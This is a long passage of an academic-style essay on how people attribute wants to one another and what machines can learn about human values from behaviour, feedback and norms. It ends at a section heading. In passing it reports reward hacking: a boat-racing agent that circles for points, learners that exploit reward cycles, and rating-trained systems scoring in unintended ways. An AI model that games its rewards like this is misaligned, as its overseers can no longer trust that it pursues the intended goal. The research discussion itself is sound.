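Irrationality is a more serious problem, because more evidence may not remove it. If the man goes on choosing in a circle for years, there may be no fact about which of the three goals he wants most. Neighbours who consider strolling idle will say that his strolls are the lapses, and their shared way of making his preferences consistent may be all there is to agree on. But this applies only where someone's preferences really are inconsistent, so it gives no reason to doubt that a thirsty man wants water.

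The comparison with presents also supports less than it seems to. Bruno tactfully gives Tulip something else, but he still correctly believes that she would enjoy the wine-tasting more. If he had concluded that she preferred opera because this was the more suitable thing to think, he would have misread her. Tact is a reason to say one thing instead of another, but a judgement, as Peters argues, needs evidence.

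Agreement is also an unreliable standard for judging what the villager who conforms wants. All his neighbours say he wants to go to the library, and he would say so too if they asked. By this standard, a newcomer who suspects that the villager would rather stroll would seem to be the worst mindreader. Apperly and colleagues can reply that their standard is what a group would conclude after enough discussion, which would bring out relevant information about him. But it would do so only if he spoke frankly. His frankness matters because it gives the others evidence of what he wants, so accuracy is still part of the standard.

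Research of this kind has used both standards. In the large study that found people read similar others more easily, young adults wrote stories from their own lives, and each writer decided the right answers. So the people who scored best were better at working out what particular writers thought, not just at agreeing with one another.

In another study that Apperly and colleagues describe, Yeung (2024) showed adults pictures of two people and asked what one of them was thinking. Of 20 young adults who saw a man with his daughter, 60 per cent thought he was concentrating on what she was saying. Of another 20 who had read that he had come to tell her he was divorcing her mother, 80 per cent thought he was worried about the news. People in their fifties, given no context, more often thought he was annoyed. Nobody could say which age group was right, because the man in the picture has no thoughts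 beyond those that viewers give him, whereas a real father could say that one of them was wrong.

### Made by society, and still real

Westfall argues in *Mindshaping and Constructing Kinds* that desires need not be a useful fiction, even if minds are partly the work of social practices. Money exists only because of how people think and act, but it is real, and economists cannot explain much without it. He relies on the philosopher Ron Mallon's account of how social categories develop. Members of a community share a conception of a category, know that the others share it, and act on it. The people it describes then become more alike and more distinct from everyone else, until the category really does explain things about them. Westfall argues that the same happens to beliefs and desires when people teach one another what these are and enforce norms about them. His argument requires only that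 such shaping is common, so it does not depend on the primacy thesis.

People can still be mistaken about what they want. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that bodily feelings become sadness when the person categorises them as sadness. Westfall objects that, as she states it, this view means nobody could be wrong about their own emotions. He prefers the view that society sets the standard for what counts as sadness, and that whether a particular episode meets it is a separate question. Society also decides what counts as a banknote, yet shopkeepers sometimes accept forgeries. Likewise, a community may have settled what counts as wanting to be a cabinetmaker without settling whether Ron wants to be one.

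For this reason, social construction competes less with the other positions than it seems to. Westfall thinks it is compatible with Dennett's view, with Jerry Fodor's realism about beliefs and desires, and even with Paul Churchland's prediction that neuroscience will do without beliefs and desires. If Fodor is right, psychologists might need one notion of belief to explain how a mind works internally, and social scientists might need another.

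Westfall himself raises the problem of where to stop. People who hear often enough that they are a "classic libra" may begin to act like one, and then astrological signs seem to qualify too. The squirrel is another problem, since it presumably wanted to escape from dogs long before anyone attributed desires. A defender could say that society constructs kinds such as ambition or vocation, but that simply wanting something is older. Most goals that people argue about are constructed, but the customer's desire for food, or the man's desire to be left alone, may owe very little to society.

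### Speaking for oneself

People usually take each other's word about their own minds, and philosophers call this first-person authority. On the standard view, people deserve this deference because they have special access to their own mental states. McGeer argues that they instead have the kind of authority an author has. On the standard view, a woman who says that she wants to go to the cinema is reporting a belief about her desire. But she must be able to express that belief directly, without first forming a belief about it, or she would need an endless series of beliefs before she could speak. McGeer asks why she could not then express the desire directly too. If someone asks whether she really wants to go, she answers by making up her mind, as Moran describes.

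It follows that when a person's words and actions do not match, she mainly needs to bring them into line, as the man who has decided to stop smoking must. People constantly fail at this, so McGeer does not make authority depend on success. A person keeps her authority as long as she is still disposed to answer for the mismatch and correct it.

McGeer uses the same idea to explain the difference between wanting something and valuing it. On her account, values are desires that a person judges she ought to have and tries to regulate herself by, even when other desires are stronger. Judging by how often he smokes, the smoker wants a cigarette more than he wants to stop, but he values stopping. So "what does he want?" can have two true answers. Someone predicting whether he will smoke in the next hour should consider his craving, while a friend deciding whether to offer him a cigarette should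 consider what he values.

This account works best for goals that a person can settle by thinking about them. People can't make themselves hungry by deciding to be, and a man who sincerely says he no longer minds his brother's success may be wrong. McGeer also acknowledges that the norms people use to regulate themselves can be unjust, as many norms about gender and race are. A person may therefore come to speak with full authority about a goal she acquired from an unjust norm.

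### The cabinetmaker's son

The positions differ more over the middle of Peters's story about Ron than over its beginning or end. At first Ron practises to get his father's attention. On the standard view, his father Will's belief that Ron wants to be a cabinetmaker is false. Dennett and Davidson can agree, because the belief would lead Will to expect, wrongly, that Ron would carry on if the attention stopped. Agreement among the people involved is a poorer guide to what Ron wants at this stage, because Will, his customers and Ron's grandparents may all accept the attribution, and Ron may accept it too while his father is in the room.

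By the end Ron wants the trade, so Will's belief is true on every view, but that does not make it true earlier. Peters emphasises that people who make such attributions take them to describe something already true, and Will was wrong that Ron already wanted the trade. A neighbour who had said that Ron would come to want it would have been right from the start.

In an intermediate case, Ron has begun to enjoy the work and sometimes planes a board when nobody is at home, but would give it up for a place on a ship. A defender of the standard view can say that a weak desire is growing stronger, and that there is no sharp point at which it becomes wanting to be a cabinetmaker. This seems right as far as it goes. But if someone asks Ron what he wants to do with his life, he can decide instead of measuring the strength of his desire. If he says "cabinetmaking", then looks for an apprenticeship and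 turns down the ship, there is a fact about what he wants that was not there before he answered. This is the best case for McGeer's view, but it depends on the answer being his own, and the same words could be another attempt to please his father.

### Accepting a demeaning description

Suppose a woman has undiagnosed depression, and her family has told her for years that she is lazy and does not want to work. She has come to say the same about herself. She and her family agree, the description predicts that she will not apply for jobs, and she states it with the authority people normally have about themselves.

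Fernández Castro and Núñez de Prado-Gordillo bring together several papers on such cases in *Reshaping Normalcy*, a 2026 symposium on mindshaping and mental health. In one of them, Manuel Almagro Holgado and Núñez de Prado-Gordillo criticise the mindshaping theorists' account of first-person authority, which says that people take one another's word by default because they could not coordinate unless they could rely on each other to act as they say. They accept that taking someone's word can be a way of respecting her. But they think the default is an idealisation, because people also use attributions to exclude others, as when opponents of feminism claim that feminists believe in matriarchy. They argue that when a harmful self-description keeps someone from understanding herself better, others should sometimes suspend judgement about it, or even be suspicious of it.

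The standard view gives the simplest explanation of what is wrong with the woman's description, which is that she wants to work, her illness prevents her, and she has misread herself. Dennett and Davidson could reach the same verdict from the rest of her behaviour, for instance if she envies friends who have jobs, or writes applications at night and deletes them in the morning. Job applications made after the depression lifted would be weaker evidence, since the treatment might have given her the desire to work.

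The problem for Apperly and colleagues is that she and the people around her accept her family's attribution, but people who have had depression would probably reject it. They expect different groups to reach different conclusions, and they advise researchers to think carefully about who gets to decide which interpretations are better. That is good advice, but agreement cannot determine which group to listen to.

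McGeer's idea of values suggests that others don't have to believe what the woman says about herself, though McGeer's account may seem to require it. The woman is ashamed of what she says, thinks she ought to want to work, and has tried to make herself work. By McGeer's definition, working is close to being one of the woman's values, and someone who defers to her should defer to that as well.

In another symposium paper, Fernández Castro and Núñez de Prado-Gordillo discuss the concepts people have available to describe themselves. Some, which they call impostor concepts, distort people's experience. Someone who thinks of depression as ordinary sadness, or as a mark of poetic genius, may not recognise how disabling it is. They argue that a concept's legitimacy depends partly on how well it fits the person's values and on whether she can regulate herself by it, and not on whether it matches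 an existing border between the self and the illness. They favour concepts from communities that resist the dominant descriptions, whose members know how to see themselves both through those descriptions and through their own. They don't think every concept is legitimate, since nobody can change at will the expectations that come with a concept.

It is hard to see how a concept can distort something that was never definite. One could reply that it distorts the woman's relation to her values, or that facts about her sleep and concentration remain whatever she calls them. Either reply assumes some facts about her that do not depend on the description. Replacing "lazy" with "depressed" would not be neutral either. In *Psychiatry as Mind-shaping*, Russell (2024) argues that psychiatric categories also regulate the people they describe, and that everyone with an interest in these categories should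 have a critical part in how they develop.

Suppose nobody intervenes, and after ten years the woman really has stopped wanting to work. The family's attribution is now true, and it became true in much the same way as Will's belief about Ron. Since she now agrees with her family and they are right about what she wants, any objection has to be that they talked her out of something she valued, whereas Ron gained a trade he is glad to have.

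## What can a machine learn about values by watching people?

A machine that learned what people want by observing what they do would find that the depressed woman never applies for jobs, and might infer that she does not want one. If she still wants to work, the machine would be making the same mistake as her family, without any input from them.

A value learner is a machine that infers what people want from their behaviour, choices or feedback. One reason to build value learners is that it is hard to write down a goal for a machine without leaving something out. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of a program trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program found a bug that earned a high score for crashing round in circles, and never finished the course.

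### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. It is a form of inverse planning that infers a score for everything the person might do, instead of a single goal. Most current methods also use the choice rule from the raised-hand example, in which people usually pick the better option but make random mistakes.

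A machine could copy what people do, but it may need to do better than they do, or to act in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. A program that copies a learner driver will copy his swerves. If it instead works out that he wants to stay in his lane, it can drive straighter than he does.

It is difficult to infer people's values from their behavior because their mistakes are systematic. A man who has decided to stop smoking may still light a cigarette whenever he is stressed. A learner that models mistakes as random will infer that he wants the cigarettes.

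### Why more data and simpler explanations do not help

A machine could try to learn a person's mistakes along with his wants, but Armstrong and Mindermann show why this is difficult. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what he wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all his skill and all his biases. The machine has to recover both parts from his behaviour alone.

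Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Suppose a man goes to the library every day. All of these explanations fit:

| What he wants | How he turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To be at the library | He picks the best means |
| To be anywhere but the library | He always picks the worst means |
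| Nothing at all | He goes to the library regardless |
| To do, at each moment, exactly what he does | He takes whatever pays most at once |

A machine that cannot choose between such explanations could do a great deal of harm by acting on the wrong one. Its regret is how far the result falls short of the best it could have done for the person. Whatever the machine does, its regret would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that it cannot rule out.

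Scientists often choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out the explanation. An explanation's planner and reward function together determine the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a program that already describes the behaviour needs only a few more lines to write out either of the last two rows of the table, so these absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. The second row is the first with a minus sign in front of both parts, so it is about as simple as the first.

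The argument depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character, and Armstrong and Mindermann can exclude this only by requiring the language to be "reasonable". They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation a sensible person would give is more complex than the absurd ones, partly because it must contain so much detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An account of these people's rationality has to state how strong this effect is and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person, depending on the order of the questions.

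The third claim matters less than it may seem. Even if the sensible explanation were as simple as the absurd ones, a preference for simplicity would give a person's wants and their exact opposites about the same probability.

Watching for longer does not help either, because the proof already gives the learner what the person would do in every possible situation.

### What people assume about one another

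People face the same problem but mostly cope with it, and they often agree about what others want and when others have blundered. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. If researchers could identify them and build them into a machine, it might be able to learn the rest from data.

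A poker example in the paper shows how much the goal we infer depends on such assumptions. Alice holds two kings, which with the cards on the table give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice matches his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't hold the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she has judged from his confidence that he does hold them. The two goals are opposites, and neither requires her to be irrational.

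Nearly everyone watching Alice play poker would say that she wants the money. They would usually be right, because people who play poker have generally learned to play for money. But if Alice is playing because she is attracted to Bob, everyone at the table will still agree that she wants the money, and they will be wrong.

This complicates the hope of borrowing people's assumptions, because those assumptions come from different sources. The assumption that people usually choose sensible means to their ends probably depends little on community, since infants seem to make it in their first year. Building it into a machine would rule out the interpretation that a man always picks the worst means. But the assumption that someone leaving the house at ten in the morning must be going somewhere in particular may be specific to one village. If the mindshaping thesis is right, much of what interpreters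 share is local in this way, and it is accurate because the people they interpret have learned to conform to it. A machine that adopted these local assumptions would interpret members of the community well in public, outsiders less well, and members with private wishes badly.

A defender of mindshaping might object that children do learn these assumptions, through correction. A mother who says "that was a silly thing to do" tells her child something about rationality beyond what the action shows. But in the proof, her words are just more behaviour, so a machine still has to assume that she means them and that she judges silliness fairly.

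### The villager, watched by a machine

The village example shows how a learner that assumes people are roughly rational can still go wrong. The villager values the library at 2, the station at 0, and strolling at 3, or 1 when his neighbours question him. If he follows the usual choice rule with a degree of rationality of 1, then while the neighbours are around he goes to the library 67 per cent of the time, strolls 24 per cent and goes to the station 9 per cent.

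A learner that sees only these choices, and does not consider the neighbours, will conclude that he values the library 1 more than strolling, when he actually values it 1 less. A second man, who does not mind questions and values strolling at only 1, would produce the same percentages, so the learner could not tell the two men apart even after a million observations.

A learner could tell the two descriptions apart by watching the man for a few days without the neighbours. With nobody to question him, the first man strolls 71 per cent of the time and the second still strolls 24 per cent. If the learner initially thought the two descriptions equally likely and saw the man stroll on three private days out of three, it would favour the first by about 24 to 1. It would also help if the neighbours became less inquisitive. If the penalty for their questions fell to 1, the first man would stroll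 47 per cent of the time and the second man's rate would not change.

Varying the audience cannot rule out every explanation of a man's behavior. A third man might dislike strolling most of all, dislike the library a little less, enjoy being questioned, and reliably pick the option he values least. His values are the reverse of the first man's, yet he would act the same way on both public and private days. Only an assumption about rationality excludes him, so a value learner needs such an assumption as well as varied situations, which separate the first man from the second.

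A learner that never gets the varied situations will make at least three kinds of mistake about the first man:

| Situation | What the learner predicts | What he usually does |
|---|---|---|
| *Private choice.* The neighbours are away. | He goes to the library. | He strolls. |
| *New option.* A friend offers to lend him a dog. Nobody questions a man with a dog. | He declines, since he does not care for wandering about. | He walks the dog every day. |
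| *Changed norm.* Strolling becomes respectable. | He goes on visiting the library. | He strolls. |

Nobody could foresee any of this from the learner's record in the village, because the learner has predicted his public behaviour as well as anyone could.

A signaller can also mislead a learner, even when he has nothing to hide. The man who wanted his neighbour to understand him took the library lane about twice as often as the main road. A learner that ignores the neighbour will infer that he finds the lane easier by about 0.7 units of effort, when he finds it harder by 0.5. If it then plans his route for a day when nobody is watching, it will send him down the lane, which is the longer way.

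### Two uses of human agreement

The machine's developers could ask people about the villager instead of watching him. Much current training relies on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare a system's outputs, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the system to produce outputs that this program scores highly. Developers often treat a label as more reliable when several annotators give it.

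If the developers asked the neighbours what the man wants, everyone would say that he wants to go to the library. A learner that treated their agreement as the correct answer would make the same mistake as it would from watching him, but with more confidence. The same norm produced both his behaviour and the neighbours' answers, so the answers are not independent evidence, and employing more annotators from the village would not help.

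The same labels are good evidence of what the village counts as a reason for leaving the house. There are few better sources for predicting how a stranger's walk would strike people there. So agreement among annotators can support a conclusion about the community even when it is misleading about the person they are describing.

Developers often use labels in this second way without saying so. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that annotators usually judge replies against a standard, such as how well they follow the instructions or whether they are harmful, rather than report what they personally would like. On this view, training from feedback is a way of learning standards, though its designers describe it as learning preferences.

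Even as evidence of standards, agreement has limits. Tan and colleagues argue that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, a system trained on the majority's labels will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest that developers might choose annotators from the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the harm. For attributions, that is the person being described, but the villager would be a useful annotator only if he could answer frankly.

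The purpose of the question also matters. Apperly and colleagues observe that an assumption that works well for predicting someone's behavior may work less well for assigning blame or challenging how he sees himself. "He wants to go to the library" is a good label for predicting a man's public walks but a poor one for choosing him a present. If a data set doesn't record who supplied a label and for what purpose, a learner can't tell which uses of it are safe.

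### Learning norms instead of preferences

If behaviour and labels are better evidence of norms than of private wishes, perhaps machines should learn norms. Tan and colleagues give broader reasons for this. Preferences change as people learn, reflect and adapt to what is available. They also depend on other people. Sometimes this is only a matter of convenience, as when somebody follows a custom to avoid trouble, but people can also care about others or a shared norm for their own sake, as with a parent's concern for a child or a feminist's wish to uphold a norm of equality.

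The distinction resembles the one between conforming and internalising, and it shows why a learner should not simply remove the effect of every social influence to find out what somebody really wants. Removing the effect of the neighbours' questions reveals something about the villager, but removing everything Ron learned from his father would also remove the cabinetmaking goals that the learner is meant to help him with.

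Tan and colleagues therefore propose that a machine should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would not assume it knows what a person wants, or apply conclusions about one part of his life to another without good reason. It would recognise that some choices have no best answer and leave those to him. It would also give weight to his values, which may take priority over his immediate requests, and refuse to help him harm others. It would still have to learn about the villager, but its mistakes about him would do less damage because it would not be trying to maximise its estimate of his preferences.

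The proposal is also practical, because a machine has to learn far fewer norms than preferences, and people who disagree about what is best overall can often still agree on rules. Tan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function is appropriate for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people are willing to weigh cost against comfort on a single scale.

Norms are also hard to infer from behaviour. If nobody in the village ever strolls, people may disapprove of strolling or may simply not enjoy it. To tell which, a learner has to see what happens when somebody strolls, and the more closely people conform, the less often anybody does.

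A more serious objection is that norms can be unjust or unwanted. If all the villagers secretly preferred strolling, a machine that had learned the norm perfectly would help maintain it even though none of them wanted it. In other places, a norm might keep women out of work or force people to hide their religion. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive.

They argue that machines should follow standards that the people affected have negotiated, or would accept if they negotiated fairly, rather than whatever norms exist. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) makes a related proposal that a machine with limited time should approximate what the parties would agree to, partly so that nobody can impose a view on everyone else.

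This answers the objection in principle, but the original difficulty remains. To work out what the villagers would agree to, a machine has to know that they would rather stroll, and their public behaviour suggests the opposite. Tan and colleagues still accept preferences as evidence about people's values, but in the village that evidence would have to come from private choices or a secret ballot. If the villagers could hold such a ballot, they might not need the machine to guess. Tan and colleagues recognise that their proposal depends on political institutions as well as technical work, since people who are to endorse shared standards must "make sure that a 'we' exists to endorse them".

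### Is a language model an outsider?

A learner that watches people in the street starts with almost no knowledge of their practice. A large language model, by contrast, is trained to predict text on an enormous amount of human writing, in which people ascribe goals to one another in novels, court reports, advice columns and quarrels. People also write about wishes that they hide from their neighbours, so the model's evidence is wider than public behaviour. If the villager has ever written anonymously that he longs to wander about, a language model may have learned that such people exist.

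By McGeer's standard, however, a member must do more than know the conventions, because her chess player also accepts correction and corrects others. Developers correct language models, and users complain to them. But a complaint does not usually change how the model treats the next user, and people do not expect the model to feel bound by what it said last week, as a colleague would. Correction also runs mostly one way, whereas McGeer's players can argue about which of them broke the rules.

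Language models therefore offer a test of the regulative view. If a system that nobody holds to account in this way can interpret people as well as members of a practice do, then exposure to the practice is enough to interpret it. That would favour the standard view, though not conclusively, because developers shape the models' answers in training.

The evidence on attributions is mixed. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), language models match people on static tests of understanding other minds, such as questions about what a character in a story believes. But there is limited evidence that they do it the same way people do, and the connection between representing a belief and planning an action is brittle. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models on estimating what story characters know and using that to predict what they will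 do next. Most of the leading models they tried performed near chance on both tasks, and much worse than people, though newer models may do better. The two findings are compatible if the models have learned the familiar questions better than the ability those questions are meant to test.

Researchers have also tested language models on Schelling's problem of matching a partner without communicating. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 Americans and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer, others had to give the same answer as an unseen partner, and others had to give a different one. The table shows how often two answers were the same.

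| Pair | Just naming something | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models adjusted to the task, as people did. The number 1 made up about 6 per cent of their answers when the task was to name any positive number, and 79 per cent when it was to match a partner. But much of their agreement came from already being alike. Copies of one model gave the same answer more than half the time when the task gave them no reason to, and about a quarter of the time when the task was to differ. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy, or was "another person", made little difference on average. The Chileans and South Africans, by contrast, changed their answers a great deal when their partner might be foreign.

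These figures do not show how often a model would match a person. A group of models could agree perfectly on answers that no human would give.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. They gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models agreed with one another about as well as the people did on the Amsterdam questions, but clearly less well on the Nottingham ones. They failed mostly where the obvious answer depended on culture. People drew on shared associations, while the models tended to choose the structurally central option. More reasoning did not help, and one model often reasoned at length and then picked the first option in a shuffled list.

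Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to or above the human level. So the models had absorbed some of the relevant conventions but did not use them unless prompted. Aharon and colleagues warn that this prompting brings the models closer to what one particular population finds obvious, not to what people in general find obvious.

Another test paired two models with the recorded choices of university students in the Bargaining Table game, where two players each decide, without talking, which of them should get each disk on a board. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The larger model disagreed with the students on few disks and did about as well as a strategy of giving each disk to the nearer player. Judging nearness takes little cultural knowledge, which may be why the model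 did well here but worse on the Nottingham questions.

A language model learns many human conventions from text, without living among the people who follow them. It applies these conventions unevenly and faces no consequences for breaking them. No one knows whether this lack of accountability explains any of its mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar models, only some of which had to answer to the same people over a long period and faced consequences for misreading them.

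### Reasons not to be alarmed

Even a simple learner from outside a community can interpret much of what its members do by assuming that they act efficiently, as people do when they watch a squirrel. A robot that hands people tools or a program that steers a car around pedestrians may rarely need anything more.

People also often endorse their own conformity. A man who would find a tracksuit more comfortable wears a dark suit to a funeral, and he would not want an assistant to lay out the tracksuit because it had learned of this preference. Even if he could abolish the custom, he would keep it. In other cases, people may dislike a norm but still care about their neighbours' good opinion, which is also a real preference.

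On an ordinary day, the learner in the village is right about what the villager should do. While the neighbours are watching, the library is his best option, so a machine that helps him reach it is useful to him. Its mistake leaves him worse off only in the situations in the table above, when the audience, the options or the norm changes.

Many learners do have data on such changes. Music services record what people play when they are alone, and online shops record what people buy when no other shoppers can see. These private records can distinguish conformists from enthusiasts, provided that people do not treat the machine itself as an audience. They also give whoever holds them information that people may have had good reason to keep from their neighbours.

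The reassurance is weakest for people whose wishes their community does not recognise. They have the most reason to conform, so their public behaviour misleads a learner most, and annotators are least likely to have a name for what they want. A learner could predict most people in the village very well and still be wrong about everyone in this group. Its average accuracy would not reveal this, so its developers would have to check its predictions for this group against the group's private choices.

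## What changes when people and machines respond to each other?

The learner in the village only watched. If the villager knew about the learner, he could act differently to inform or mislead it. If the learner acted on its conclusions, it could change what the villager does next.

### Teaching a machine

An assistance game models a person and a machine that work towards the same goal, which only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced the idea with a human and a robot that receive the same reward. The human knows the reward function, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible one. Both do better if the robot finds out what the human wants, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, even without instructions to do so.

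Suppose the man walking to the library has a robot that goes ahead with either his library books or his suitcase. Bringing the right one is worth 2 to him and, by design, 2 to the robot. As before, taking the main road subtracts 1 from his reward and gives the robot no clue to his destination, so it brings the right thing half the time and his expected reward is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. Taking the library lane subtracts 1.5, but a robot that sees him take it will bring the books, which leaves him with 0.5, so he takes the lane. In the earlier village example we assumed that he cared about being understood, but here he has a practical reason to signal where he is going.

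A robot that expects this can read more into his choice. If he takes the main road, he probably doesn't mind what it brings. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), in the best pair of strategies the human chooses actions partly for what they convey, and the robot takes this into account when interpreting them. Each has to allow for the other's reasoning, as Lewis's players do. Computing the best strategies still takes too long for a robot that has to help someone in real time, so the paper looks for strategies that can be computed quickly enough. Zawidzki's tractability problem therefore arises for machines too, but for them, as for people, it rules out only the exact solution.

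The man has no reason to mislead a robot that works only for him. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that serves several people who want different things. Suppose two neighbours share a robot that will spend the afternoon on the job they value more between them. One who slightly prefers a tidy lawn could mow all morning to make it seem that he cares about it a lot. Fickinger and colleagues study how far having to do this kind of work reduces the incentive to mislead.

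### Praise as a message

People also teach machines by rewarding and punishing them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* whether people use rewards as incentives or as messages. Participants taught cartoon dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. They could respond to each step with feedback ranging from a mild electric shock to treats, with scolding and praise in between.

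The two uses of rewards lead to different behaviour if a participant rewards every step towards the house. A dog that takes a treat to mean "that was the right step" will learn the route, but one that only wants as many treats as possible will step forward, step back and step forward again, without ever going in. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. The boat that scored points by crashing round in circles failed in the same way.

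In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants gave feedback that contained such a cycle, even by their own judgement of which rewards and punishments a dog would accept. The result hardly changed when another 80 people used only physical responses or only verbal ones. Of the original 39, 15 roughly marked steps as right or wrong, but 16 rewarded any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction, which neither account had predicted.

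In three later experiments, with 180 participants each, people taught simulated learners over ten rounds and could see the learners' progress. They easily taught learners that interpreted feedback as a message. Learners that maximised reward mostly stayed on the path but often failed to enter the house. A simulated teacher that saved its rewards for the final step could teach every kind of learner, so the task was possible. But participants whose learners were exploiting them did not cut the rewards for earlier steps any more than other participants did.

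In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) similarly found that people expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it sent a message.

These teachers assumed that the learner would try to work out what they meant. Children usually do, so a hug can teach a two-year-old that using the toilet is right, not just that it produces hugs. A machine that maximises approval responds to every reward without learning what the teacher meant by it. Developers who train a system on people's ratings face the same difficulty, since the system may find ways to score highly that no rater meant to endorse. Real dog trainers might do better than people who had ten rounds with a cartoon, so the experiments show a strong initial habit but not a fixed limit.

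### Should a machine assume that people are teaching?

If people use rewards as messages, a machine might benefit from interpreting everything they do as teaching. It could also be wrong, since someone who takes the library lane may simply like the lane. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer when a robot cannot tell whether a person is teaching it. A literal person just pursues her goal, while a pedagogic person acts to show the robot what her goal is. A literal robot assumes that people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that they are pedagogic.

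In their example, a robot has to learn whether people may walk on the grass. If they may, a literal person uses the grass and the pavement equally often, but a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If they may not, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot puts the probability that the grass is forbidden at 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds. A pedagogic robot is certain that it is forbidden, because it assumes the person is teaching and would otherwise have used the grass. That certainty is unfounded if the person was not teaching, whereas a literal robot that fails to recognize teaching only draws a weaker conclusion than it could have.

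Milli and Dragan prove that this holds whenever the person and the robot share a payoff. The pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, though some may tie:

1. a teacher with a pedagogic robot
2. a teacher with a literal robot
3. a literal person with a literal robot
4. a literal person with a pedagogic robot

Each robot is by definition the best partner for the kind of person it assumes, so the first pair does at least as well as the second, and the third at least as well as the fourth. The second pair does at least as well as the third because a teacher adapts her behaviour to the literal robot, while the person in the third pair makes no effort to teach. Wrongly assuming that people are teaching is therefore never better than wrongly assuming that they are not.

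They then tested both robots on the behaviour of 60 people from the earlier research on showing and doing. Some had crossed a grid of coloured tiles only to earn points, while others had also been showing a learner which colours were dangerous. The mismatches ranked in the predicted order. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one when people were teaching, although the difference was not significant. One reason is that 30 per cent of the people who were supposed to be teaching behaved more like those who weren't. In simulations, this lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent and barely affected the literal robot's, so it does not fully explain the result.

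The pedagogic robot did poorly despite its more accurate model of people. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting people's behaviour and still be worse at inferring their goals. The neighbours had a similar problem, even though they predicted every walk the villager took in public.

Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach, so that the machine is the one that is easy to interpret. Such a robot would resemble the partners who pressed a key at regular intervals, because it would always interpret people in the same way and let them do the adapting. Milli and Dragan's evidence comes from one artificial task, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* still builds on the pedagogic approach. People can also mark a demonstration, for example by pausing or exaggerating. A robot that recognised these signals would not need to make the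 same assumption about everything people do.

### Users who steer their recommendations

Few people teach robots, but many use recommender systems, which choose songs, videos or products for them based on their past behavior. Developers usually assume that a person's response to a song depends on the song and not on the system that chose it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and used it to test this assumption with 657 people.

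Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some people that the system would learn mainly from their likes and dislikes, and others that it would learn mainly from how long they listened. The player actually chose songs at random whatever people did, so only the instructions varied. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second 6.4.

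The researchers had also told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. On average, these people liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others, skipped more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the system.

Participants might press a button more often just because an experimenter mentioned it. Cen and colleagues point out that people who heard about listening time used the buttons less than people who heard nothing about how the system learned, although nobody had mentioned the buttons to either group. This reply is good but incomplete, because the information did not have a larger effect on people who expected recommendations, who had the most reason to care how the system learned.

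In a survey afterwards, 53 per cent said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between sessions, and nearly half described doing such things on real platforms. Some kept separate accounts for different moods or browsed privately, and some ignored things they liked to avoid seeing too many of them.

A listener who presses "like" on a song she enjoys, to get more of the same, is signalling. If she skips a guilty pleasure, she is doing something closer to conforming, because she leaves a record of a distaste she does not have. So some listeners treat the system itself as an audience, which makes private listening data less reliable for telling conformists from enthusiasts. What people do under one system also may not show what they would do under another.

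### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

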